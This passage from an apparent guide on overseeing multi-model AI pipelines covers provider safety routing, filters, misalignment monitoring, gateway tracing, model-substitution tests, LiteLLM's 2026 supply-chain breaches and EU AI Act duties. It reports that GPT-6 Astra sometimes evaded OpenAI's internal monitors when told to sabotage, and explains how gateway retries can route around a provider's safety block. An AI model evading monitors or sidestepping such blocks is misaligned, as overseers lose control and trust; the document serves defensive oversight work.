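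A delay of this kind can also affect a single application. Gateways often send requests to a second cloud service when the first is busy or down. If the second still has the old filter, a customer could get an answer from Fable in the morning and a refusal to the same question in the afternoon. Staff who recorded only the model's name would have trouble explaining the difference, so they need to record the service too and run their safety tests on each service they use.

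In August the services that got the change later had the stricter filter in the meantime, so the delay was mostly an inconvenience. A delay would be more dangerous if Anthropic were changing a filter to stop a newly discovered jailbreak, because anyone who knew the jailbreak could keep using it on the services that hadn't yet been updated. A company that learns of such an update should ask when each of its suppliers will apply it, and could send its riskiest work through an updated service until the others have it.

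### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI has moved conversations between models for a different purpose, to respond better to people in distress. In September 2025 it began testing a router for sensitive and emotional subjects in ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system could temporarily switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 for individual messages. ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the switch was obvious only to users who asked.

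A month later, OpenAI said in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that it was changing where these messages went. Its router had been sending messages showing signs of acute distress to reasoning models. For users who had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning, it would now send them to GPT-5 Instant, which could reply more quickly. OpenAI says mental health experts guided these updates. Both accounts are more than a year old, and ChatGPT may route such conversations differently now.

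The purpose is easy to defend, and a notice about a change of model could seem cold to someone in crisis. But the test covered much more than crises, and Anthropic's labels show that a provider can name the model without the user having to ask. A label below the reply or in the account's history would let users check later without interrupting the conversation.

Less information is available about switches that depend on a user's account. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a user complained that the service was replacing the selected model with a smaller one. According to the reply that closed the thread, which did not confirm the switch, OpenAI may temporarily limit access to some models because of account activity, even for paying subscribers, and could not give details of the checks. One complaint is not enough to tell how common this is.

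### Delays, errors and suspended access at OpenAI

For biology and cybersecurity requests, OpenAI's published practice relies more on delaying or withholding answers than on switching models. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes an automated check that can hold back a reply in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or the API. The user receives the reply late if it passes the check and may not receive it at all if it fails.

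In an earlier version of that article, OpenAI said that when a check on one of the larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol or Terra, caused a delay, it might offer the user a retry on Luna, a faster and less capable model without this extra check. OpenAI stressed that the retry was optional and that this control would not silently switch models. An account with many recent flagged requests could also face the check on every request to Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. The current version doesn't mention Luna, so the option may no longer exist.

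API customers can also lose access to a model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates "High" or "Critical" for hacking ability. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access and return an error with the code "cyber_policy". It can limit this to one end user if the customer attaches a safety identifier, a stable code for each user. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access.

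That is a strong reason for an insurer with thousands of customers to send identifiers. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends them for any product with individual users and suggests scrambling names or email addresses into a code that reveals no personal information. The identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so each part of the insurer's software has to attach the same code. If OpenAI is highly certain that a customer has committed a violation, it can block that customer's identifier from its models, and it says it currently has no way to unblock one.

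OpenAI's newest system examines what agents do as well as what people ask for. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system checks whether an agent has understood its instructions in consequential situations, such as deleting something or moving sensitive data. If it finds a possible problem, it can stop the conversation and return an error. The check runs separately from the agent's work, so the agent may already have finished the action by then, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. OpenAI therefore advises customers to keep human approval for important actions.

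The coverage depends on a technical choice that a manager might never hear about:

| How the company's software calls the model | What the monitoring does |
|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that links the turns of a conversation | Can stop the conversation |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Can send the customer an alert, but doesn't stop the conversation |
| Chat Completions API | Nothing, though other safety checks apply |

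These limits seem to conflict with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which says the company added the monitoring to all external use of the model that involves tools. Both statements can be true only if Astra can't use tools through Chat Completions. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* mentions only Responses API requests that use one of the linking features. A company should assume the narrowest description applies unless OpenAI confirms that the monitoring covers more.

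The monitoring can also miss problems in traffic it does cover. In tests that pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, so the test results are mainly a reason not to rely on the monitor alone.

Published safety scores don't show how much these outer checks help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its main safety tests ran on the model without the filters and other safeguards used in the live service, which makes the results useful for comparing models. In one test of hidden malicious instructions, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share of successful attacks fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. A company that sends web pages to an older model to save money may give up much of that improvement,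 and the provider's filters may or may not make up for it.

### Google's filters and programmes for trusted customers

Google Cloud's *Safety overview* describes built-in Gemini filters that customers can't adjust and optional tools they can add, such as their own lists of blocked terms. If a filter stops a reply, Google removes the text and returns a code for the reason (Google Cloud, *Safety and content filters*). If a filter stops a prompt before it reaches the model, Google returns separate feedback (Google Cloud, *Process blocked responses*).

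One of the reason codes covers sensitive personal information. An insurer could trigger it with a legitimate claim form, since claims contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details. The application needs to check for the code and send such cases to a person. Otherwise, an empty reply could look like a form with nothing to report.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its newest models, also covers monitoring after launch, action against accounts and access for trusted customers. Google first offered Argon to vetted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, describes this access as free of the usual guardrails.

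Anthropic and OpenAI run similar programmes, so a company can't tell from a model's name alone which safeguards apply. OpenAI's approval for cybersecurity work applies only to a particular person or service, project, model and product, so two departments of one company could send the same request to the same model and get different results. Upgrading to a newer model can also bring restrictions back. Anthropic offers verified security teams Opus 5 with fewer cyber restrictions, but it doesn't yet offer Opus 5.5 on those terms.

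### Which models get the checks, and who is told

| Service | Models or traffic covered | What happens to a flagged request | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps | Fable, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, with different rules for each | Usually moves to an Opus model | A notice, and the name of the model that answered |
| Anthropic's API | The same models | Stops, or moves if the customer has set a fallback | A stop reason, and a record of each model used |
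| ChatGPT's safety router (2025) | Sensitive and emotional messages | Moves to another model for that message | The model's name, if the user asks |
| OpenAI's biology and cyber checks | Depends on the model and the check | Waits, fails or leads to loss of access | A delay notice or an error |
| Gemini on Google's cloud | Gemini models | Stops | A reason code |

Anthropic gives the clearest information about which model answered, if the customer's software reads it. Google and OpenAI's API mostly return no answer, so the question rarely arises. That is simpler to oversee because the customer decides what happens next, but the customer is then responsible for deciding well.

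Providers generally reserve their strictest checks for their most capable models. OpenAI's extra check applied to Sol and Terra but not Luna, and Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a biology fallback that Opus 5 lacks. This is reasonable if the worry is weapons or large cyberattacks, because a weaker model can contribute less. But a small model can still insult a customer, reveal an address or give bad advice about a gas leak, and a company that routes most of its work to cheap models will often have the fewest provider checks where it has the most traffic.

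### Requests and models outside a provider's view

A provider can check only the text that reaches its own computers. In the burst-pipe claim, the provider's filters, monitoring and account rules did not apply to the student model, because the insurer ran that model itself. The same is true of any open-weight model that a company runs on its own machines. If a cloud company hosts the model instead, the cloud company could run checks, but the original developer still receives none of the text.

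Where a model runs therefore matters more than how it was trained. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company checks its own models, including all fine-tuned ones. If the insurer had fine-tuned an OpenAI model on OpenAI's service, its classifier would have had some outside supervision. Training an open-weight student on the same labels and running it in-house leaves all the supervision to the insurer.

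Whether a provider's filters cover a student's output also depends on the order of the steps. Since Anthropic's filters read everything the model reads, they would cover the student's output if the insurer passed it to Fable or Opus at the next step. But if the student wrote the final message to the customer, no provider would receive it.

When a company uses several providers, each one sees even less of the task. If Claude extracts the facts and a GPT model writes the letter, Anthropic and OpenAI each see only one part, and neither learns what the other flagged. Safety identifiers help OpenAI group requests from one end user, but they don't show which requests belong to the same claim. The thief who sent the insurer four messages would probably escape notice even with an identifier, because the checks linked to identifiers mainly concern biology, chemistry and hacking, not changes of bank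 account.

A company's fallback rules can also bypass a provider's block. Gateways commonly retry a failed request on another provider's model, which is sensible during an outage. But if the gateway treats OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error as an ordinary failure, it will send the flagged request to a second provider that doesn't know the first one blocked it. OpenAI tells customers not to retry automatically after its misalignment monitoring stops a workflow, but it can't enforce that advice on calls to another provider's model. The company has to program its gateway to retry after an outage but send safety-blocked requests to a person or to a fallback that staff have chosen for that purpose.

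## Company gateways: logs, monitoring and a security breach

A company can write a retry rule of this kind once, in its gateway, and apply it to every model. The gateway is also a natural place for oversight because it is the one shared service that can record calls to several providers and to the company's own models together. But it also puts the company's access keys and private text in one place, and in 2026 attackers twice took over releases of a popular gateway.

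### What a gateway does with a request

The gateway maker LiteLLM gives applications one interface to more than 100 models, and its documentation and release notes describe most of the usual functions. Suppose the home insurer's assistant sends the burst-pipe email through such a gateway. The order of the steps can vary, but they would be roughly these:

1. Identify the caller. The assistant presents a key that the gateway issued to it. The gateway holds the providers' own keys, so the assistant doesn't need them.
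2. Apply policy. The gateway checks which models and tools the assistant may use. LiteLLM (2026) gives an example of a key that works only with Anthropic's models, and LiteLLM's *v1.100.0* enforces lists of permitted tools for teams and users.
3. Check spending. The company can set a budget for a user or a team.
4. Choose a model. The company's staff can define their own levels of difficulty and assign a model to each. If a call fails, the gateway can retry it or use a fallback.
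5. Filter. The gateway can run safety filters, including ones that the company has programmed itself.
6. Record. The gateway logs the call and its cost, and can send a trace to monitoring software.

These rules can change when the company upgrades the gateway. According to LiteLLM's *v1.95.0* release notes, the previous version had started applying a user's personal budget on top of the team's, and the new one reversed this. An employee who had used up a personal budget could have lost access to a team's models after one upgrade and regained it after the next. In February 2026, LiteLLM also blocked a new Claude model for about three hours for some customers whose rules allowed all Anthropic models, because its internal list of models was out of date. Staff should therefore test the gateway's rules after every upgrade, as they would test a new model.

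### What a useful trace contains

To investigate a mistake, staff need to know which calls belonged to the task, which call started which, which model the application requested, and which model and version answered. They also need the reason for the routing choice, the filter results, the tool calls and the name of the person or team responsible.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, covers about half of this list. The table compares the list with OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as they stood in spring 2026. (A span is the record of one call within a trace.)

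| What staff need | What the conventions provide |
|---|---|
| The task | An identifier for the trace, and one for the conversation when available |
| The parent call | An identifier in each span |
| The model requested | A field that software must fill in if it has the name |
| The model and version that answered | A recommended field |
| The reason for the routing choice | No specific field |
| Filter results | No specific field |
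| Tool calls | Recommended fields for the tool's name and the call's identifier; optional ones for inputs and results |
| The responsible owner | No specific field |

Companies can add their own fields for the missing items, but different teams may then name the same field differently. The reason for a routing decision is easiest to record if the routing rules are simple. In a discussion that LiteLLM summarises, users argued that a fixed, numbered version of the rules lets staff explain afterwards why a response suddenly cost four times as much. It would also let them explain why a weaker model answered a sensitive question.

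Even the existing provider field can be misleading. It identifies the format of the record and may not name the company that made the model, because many services copy OpenAI's interface. If the insurer ran its student model behind such an interface, the trace could list the provider as "openai". The conventions suggest using the model names and the server's address to identify the system. The address can also show which service handled a request when a company buys the same model through two cloud services with different filters.

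The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the repository had no official release by 21 August. In October, Fngi (2026) still described them as unstable in *Day 29｜展望*, a Chinese-language article for engineers, and warned that a monitoring screen may silently omit some data after a field is renamed. For example, one earlier version replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", according to Greptime (2026). A weekly count of calls to one provider could fall to zero simply because the software had begun using the new name.

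Building complete traces also takes work. Agent frameworks are ready-made software for managing an agent's steps. In Datadog's data, the share of organisations using one rose from about 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% a year later. Frameworks can add retries and extra steps that engineers didn't write. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that for each new framework, engineers have to find where to attach the recording software, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it. The project is testing whether AI agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing their work.

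### A trace of the burst-pipe claim

The insurer's trace might look like this invented example, which adds a tool call that looks up the customer's policy. All five spans include the task identifier "claim-4821" and list the home claims team as owner.

| Call | Parent | Requested | Answered | Reason for the choice | Filter result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Handle email | None | Claims assistant | Assistant, version 31 | New email | Not run |
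| 2. Extract facts | 1 | Small model | Small model, August version | Fixed rule for forms | Passed |
| 3. Classify claim | 1 | Student model | Student model, version 14 | Fixed rule for labels | Not run |
| 4. Look up cover | 1 | Policy database | Policy database | Step in the assistant's code | Not run |
| 5. Draft letter | 1 | Frontier model | Frontier model, October version | Fixed rule for refusals | Passed |

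This trace would show staff which models handled the claim, but not why the result was wrong. Every call succeeded, and both filters passed the text. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to open the text of call 2 and notice that the word "burst" appears in the email but is missing from the form.

By default, software that follows the conventions does not record that text, because it is often sensitive and large. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace. The insurer's engineers could then check speed and model names without reading customers' emails, while trained claims staff could open the emails when they needed to.

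If a provider switched models, the "requested" and "answered" columns would differ. With Anthropic's API, the gateway would also have to save the separate usage record in case two models wrote the reply.

### Reviewing traces afterwards

Some problems show up in simple counts. Suppose the insurer handles 1,000 water damage claims a month and normally refuses about 40 as gradual leaks. Chance alone would typically move that number by about six (the square root of 40). If refusals rose to 80 in the month after version 14 of the student model went live, staff would have good reason to suspect the new version and could compare its labels with those of version 13 on the same claims.

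Finding other problems requires reading whole tasks. A monitoring model can read the customer's first message, each step and the final letter, and answer specific questions, such as whether the letter contradicts the customer's account. It then passes suspicious cases to a person. That person should also read some of the cases the model did not flag, to find out what it misses. The monitoring model may well share weaknesses with the models it checks, as the tests of overlapping errors suggest.

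The sample has to be large enough to include the problem. If 1% of tasks contain a certain mistake, a random sample of 100 tasks has a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If the monitoring model detects only half of these mistakes, the chance of catching at least one among 300 tasks falls to 78%. Staff could review fewer tasks by concentrating on refusals, payments and tasks in which the router changed models.

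There is little evidence on how many companies review traces this way. The 62% of organisations in LangChain's survey that had detailed tracing did not necessarily read the records. Vendors sell tools for this work. LiteLLM's *Moyai is now open source* page lists Lens, which looks for problems in gateway traces and is built for groups of agents that generate more than 200,000 of them. A person spending one minute on each would need over 3,300 hours to read that many. The product's existence shows that such monitoring is possible, but it does not show that many companies do it or that it works well.

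Reviewing traces afterwards also can't prevent the first mistake, so payments and other actions that are hard to reverse still need a check beforehand.

### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

The name in the "answered" column normally comes from the service that supplied the model, so the trace will be wrong if the service reports the wrong name. A service might also keep the same name but run a compressed version of the model to save money, and that version would need its own safety tests.

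Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how a customer could check. The customer sends the same prompts several times to the API and to a reference copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers. A single answer proves little, because models vary their wording, but the overall pattern should match. One way to measure the difference is:

$$D = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

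Here $x$ and $x'$ are two answers from the reference copy, $y$ and $y'$ are two from the API, $k$ measures how similar two texts are, and $E$ is the average. If the services behave identically, answers from different sets are on average as similar as answers from the same set, so $D$ is zero.

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour, and $k$ is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. The reference copy answers "blue" 70% of the time and "green" 30%, while the API gives each answer half the time. Two reference answers match 58% of the time, two API answers match 50% of the time, and a reference answer matches an API answer 50% of the time. $D$ is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 1.00, or 0.08. The customer then has to check whether a difference this large could easily arise by chance with the number of answers collected.

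Gao and colleagues found that a test of this kind, using an average of only ten answers per prompt, had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations they tried. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of the models Meta had published. Compression or different settings could explain a difference, so this doesn't prove that any of the services deceived customers. The results are more than two years old and may not describe today's services, but they are still a good reason not to treat a model's name as proof of what is running.

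The test becomes much weaker if a service substitutes another model only occasionally. If it does so for a share $\alpha$ of requests, every difference in the probabilities is multiplied by $\alpha$ and $D$ by $\alpha^2$, so substitution in 10% of requests would leave a hundredth of the original $D$. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) also found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based only on text work poorly against subtle or random substitution. Tests that use the model's token probabilities were stronger, but many services don't release those probabilities.

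Customers of a closed model have no reference copy to check it against. They can compare the API's answers with ones they saved last month, or compare answers from two cloud services that sell the same model. This can reveal a difference, but not which version is the right one.

### The LiteLLM breach of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site programmers use to install Python software. LiteLLM had about 95 million downloads a month (Underhill, 2026, *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposes Credentials Across AI Ecosystems*). Researchers attributed the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

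The attack probably began with a different product, a security scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build system, which automatically tests and publishes new versions. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in that system. It didn't specify an exact version of Trivy, so it could pick up a compromised one. All the steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers apparently stole the credentials and uploaded their own versions directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean, so a customer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

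The security company Integrity360 gives this timeline, to which the table adds the release of the first version from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026):

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers publish version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers publish version 1.82.8 |
| 11:48 | The company FutureSearch discovers the attack |
| 12:44 | Attackers flood the public warning with automated comments and close it |
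| 13:38 | PyPI blocks downloads |
| 15:27 | The malicious versions are gone permanently |

The discovery was partly luck, because a bug in the malware made it copy itself until the computer crashed. The crash led FutureSearch to warn other users in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

Accounts differ on how long the compromised versions were available. LiteLLM's notice puts it at about 40 minutes, but two sources, including NHS Digital, give 13:38 as the time PyPI blocked them, three hours after the first upload. The longer estimate therefore seems more likely. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the software between 10:39 and 16:00 to check for the malware.

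The malware searched computers for access keys to cloud services, database passwords, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and credentials for Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. It also collected settings that often include keys for AI providers. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) also lists command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. Version 1.82.7 ran the malware only when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. It also installed a back door and could spread through Kubernetes.

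Many companies that ran LiteLLM as a gateway avoided the breach because the malicious versions did not affect LiteLLM's cloud service or its official Docker image, a package that contains the gateway and everything it needs to run. The people at risk had installed LiteLLM from PyPI that day without specifying an older version, or had installed other software that included it, and some may not have known they had it.

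### How many organisations the breach reached

The scale of the breach is uncertain, and the best-known figures probably overstate what LiteLLM alone caused. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* gives an early estimate of 500,000 stolen credentials but doesn't explain the count. Larger collections of data came to light in August. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, the security firm CloudSEK estimated that more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build systems "may have been exposed". Another firm, Hudson Rock, examined an archive of 433,909 files that included 118,829 collections of data from build systems, linked to 2,488 business domains.

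The figure of 434,000 build systems is so close to the number of files that it may be a count of files. If so, there were far fewer separate build systems, since one system can produce many files. Corgea (2026) also cautions that the figures don't prove LiteLLM caused all the exposure. It cites a separate count of 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations, covering TeamPCP's attacks from 19 to 24 March. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, leaves out these qualifications and attributes the full totals to LiteLLM. Overall, a series of related attacks appear to have exposed data from roughly 2,000 to 2,500 organisations, with LiteLLM as one important route.

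TechRadar reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont found some stolen keys still worked nearly five months after the attack, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

### The second breach, in October

LiteLLM responded to the March attack by separating the stages of its build system and signing its Docker images. A digital signature lets customers check that a release came from LiteLLM and that nobody has changed it since. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

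*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this attack to May, when somebody accidentally published a master key for an experimental LiteLLM tool. Staff noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the tool and found another credential there that gave full control of LiteLLM's code repositories. The attacker then stole the credentials of two engineers.

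Normally, one engineer must start a release and a special account, tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, must approve it. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one of two stolen identities to start the release and the other to approve it. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Upwind reported the attack within half an hour. PyPI blocked the version after about an hour and 45 minutes, and LiteLLM removed the last Docker images about an hour later.

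The October attack targeted gateways more directly. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the malware also took provider keys from the gateway's own database. This time the official Docker images also contained the malware, so a company that had avoided the March attack by using them could have been affected in October. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

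These breaches are strong evidence that keeping many keys in one component is risky. They provide little evidence about whether a gateway's filters catch harmful requests, because the attackers stole credentials and did not need to get past a filter.

### Separate credentials and slower updates

Some gateways are exposed without any malicious release. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key. Such a scan would miss gateways inside company networks, so the share among all gateways may be quite different. The same research found that someone with access could use the feature for custom safety filters to take control of the computer running the gateway.

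Separate credentials limit the damage only if the company also stores them separately, because a thief who breaks into one database can steal every key in it. The insurer could run one gateway for claims and another for its programmers, each with its own provider keys, spending caps and network access. Malware on the programmers' gateway would then not reach the keys for claims, but staff would have two gateways to update and two sets of logs to combine. Keys that expire quickly also help, because a thief has less time to use them.

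A signature protects against somebody who changes a release after LiteLLM publishes it, or uploads a fake one from elsewhere. Checking signatures would have helped customers against an attack like March's, but not against October's, because the signature was genuine. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from the rival gateway maker Mozilla.ai, recommends allowing releases only through an approved build process, which it says "eliminates the attack vector entirely". That claim is too strong, because the October attack went through LiteLLM's approved process. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, which an attacker could steal, but this change alone wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the build.

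Waiting before installing an update would probably have protected customers both times. PyPI blocked each set of malicious versions within about three hours, so a company that pinned its exact version and waited a week before updating would never have installed them. But waiting would also delay urgent security fixes. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers can now use AI agents to turn a published fix into an attack before customers have upgraded, and it plans to give some customers early access to fixes for the most serious flaws. A sensible policy is to delay ordinary updates and have a person review urgent ones so they can be installed sooner.

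### Calls that bypass the gateway

A gateway can control and record only the calls that reach it. Calls bypass it when a programmer puts a provider's key into an application, an employee pastes a customer's email into a personal chatbot account, or a team calls an in-house model from its own software. In the burst-pipe example, if the assistant called the student model directly, the gateway would not log the call.

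The company can find some of the calls that bypass the gateway by comparing the gateway's logs with its providers' bills. If a provider charges for 1.2 million requests and the gateway recorded one million, about 200,000 bypassed it, after allowing for any differences in how the two count retries. The comparison doesn't reveal calls from personal accounts or to models on the company's own machines. To find those, staff would have to check network traffic and keep a list of the models each team runs.

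Preventing people from bypassing the gateway works best when only the gateway has the providers' keys and the company's network blocks other routes to the providers. But this makes the company more dependent on the gateway. In one of LiteLLM's incidents, a customer's gateway repeatedly ran out of memory over three days in September 2026 and returned thousands of errors. If staff keep an emergency route for such cases, it should have its own keys, filters and logs, or the company will lose oversight during every outage.

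Traces from the applications can fill part of the gap. OpenTelemetry's software can run inside an application, so it can record calls to an in-house model that bypass the gateway. The application must pass the task identifier to every service it uses. Otherwise, the five spans of claim-4821 would look like unrelated calls.

### The privacy cost of storing prompts

The insurer can find the missing word "burst" only if it keeps an email that also mentions a customer's father and his oxygen machine. If it logs the text of every call, parts of that email may appear several times, because each model receives some of the previous one's output. An attacker who breaks into the log can read all of this text.

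Logs can also collect secrets that nobody meant to store. In March 2026, shortly before the breach, LiteLLM reported a bug in how it recorded the results of some custom filters. Companies add such filters for safety, and recording their results is good practice, but these records could include the access keys that came with a request. The keys then appeared in spending logs and traces, where anyone with access to the company's monitoring software could have read them.

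A company can remove sensitive details before it stores a trace, and Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes software that does this. Reviewers would rarely need names, account numbers or access keys to review a claim, but they might need medical details, such as the oxygen machine that made the burst-pipe claim urgent. Many checks don't need any text. Datadog, for example, estimated prompt length from character counts to avoid collecting sensitive data, and the insurer could similarly count refusals by model version.

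The insurer doesn't have to keep all the remaining text for the same length of time. If it deleted ordinary emails from its traces after 30 days instead of a year, a thief would find about 92% fewer of them. It could keep the text for refused claims until the deadline for complaints had passed, and keep model names, routing reasons and filter results for longer, since they reveal much less about customers. The law may require it to keep some of these records for a minimum period.

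## Who is answerable: laws, supervisory guidance and contracts

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, sets such a minimum. Companies will have to keep the logs of "high-risk" systems for at least six months. The home insurer's claims assistant probably isn't high-risk, so most of the Act's detailed duties don't apply to it. The insurer is still answerable to its customer for wrongly refusing her claim, because her policy is a contract between them. How much of its loss the insurer can recover from a model provider depends mostly on other contracts.

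### Provider and deployer duties in the AI Act

The Act uses "provider" for both model providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and system providers. A system provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. The insurer bought two of its three models, but it built the claims assistant for its own use, so it is probably both the system provider and the deployer.

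A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list that covers eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. The list includes assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims.

If the insurer also sold health insurance and adapted its assistant to set premiums, these duties would apply:

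| Subject | System provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build the system to record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Problems in use | Monitor the system, correct faults and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, report risks and suspend use if necessary |
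| People affected | Supply clear instructions for use | Tell people that the system helps to make decisions about them |

These duties come from Articles 12 to 14, 19, 26, 72 and 73 of the Act, among others. None of them explicitly requires a trace that links several models. But the logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, which would be difficult if each model's calls were in a separate log. A health insurer that used a chain of models would therefore be wise to keep a linked record.

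The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The stated reason is the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

Systems in use before those dates get a grace period, which ends when the provider significantly changes the design. An insurer that started pricing health cover with AI in 2026 could continue after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. It is unclear whether replacing a frontier model with a distilled one would be a significant change, so a company that plans such replacements can't be sure the grace period will last.

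### Several models as one system

Dividing the work among several models is unlikely to take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat several systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. The law firm Arthur Cox says this also applies to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

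The Act has an exception for systems that only do preparatory work, but the draft interprets it narrowly. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that directing a person to relevant data could be preparatory, while making a specific recommendation or evaluation would not be. A model that found the medical history in an application for health insurance might qualify if it worked alone. If a second model then rated the applicant a poor risk, the two together probably would not qualify. The draft was open to consultation, so the final wording may differ.

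Treating a chain as one system determines which rules apply, but not who must act when one part changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that connects AI systems from four vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and its score affects the advice on anaesthetic doses and the threshold for alarms on the ward.

In the example, the risk score's vendor retrains its model on newer patients, as planned. The score becomes more accurate for elderly people, but the same number now means something different, so the ward alarm may become less reliable even though its vendor changed nothing. Schnurr, whose paper had support from companies including Apple and Microsoft, uses the case to show that responsibility is unclear when the risk comes from the interaction between systems.

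The home insurer could have the same problem if a provider updated the small model that fills in claim forms. The student model learned from forms in the old style and might mislabel the new ones. The provider has no access to the student model, so only the insurer can test both together.

### When a company becomes the provider

A company that buys an AI system can take over the provider's duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which reproduces the amended text, lists three ways this can happen:

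- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can divide the duties differently in this case.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Changing the purpose requires no technical work on the model. In Schnurr's example, a company that uses a general-purpose AI system to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk recruiting tool. The company's role is less clear if it licenses a general assistant for all its staff and some people in human resources use it to compare candidates. An agent might also take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it, and Schnurr considers the current rule poorly suited to that situation.

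A modification is substantial if it was not planned for in the system's original assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's assessed purpose. Schnurr proposes that official guidance list the kinds of change that may affect compliance, including fine-tuning, distillation and altered safety filters. It is also uncertain whether replacing the underlying model counts as a substantial modification.

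Changes planned in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so a company with a router could describe every permitted model and the range of settings there. Moving requests between those models would then probably not be a substantial modification, but adding a newly distilled model could be. Having to describe the models in advance would also encourage the company to test each one before the router could choose it.

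When the role passes to another company, the original provider must cooperate with the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, this can include providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company should therefore check for such a statement before it starts building.

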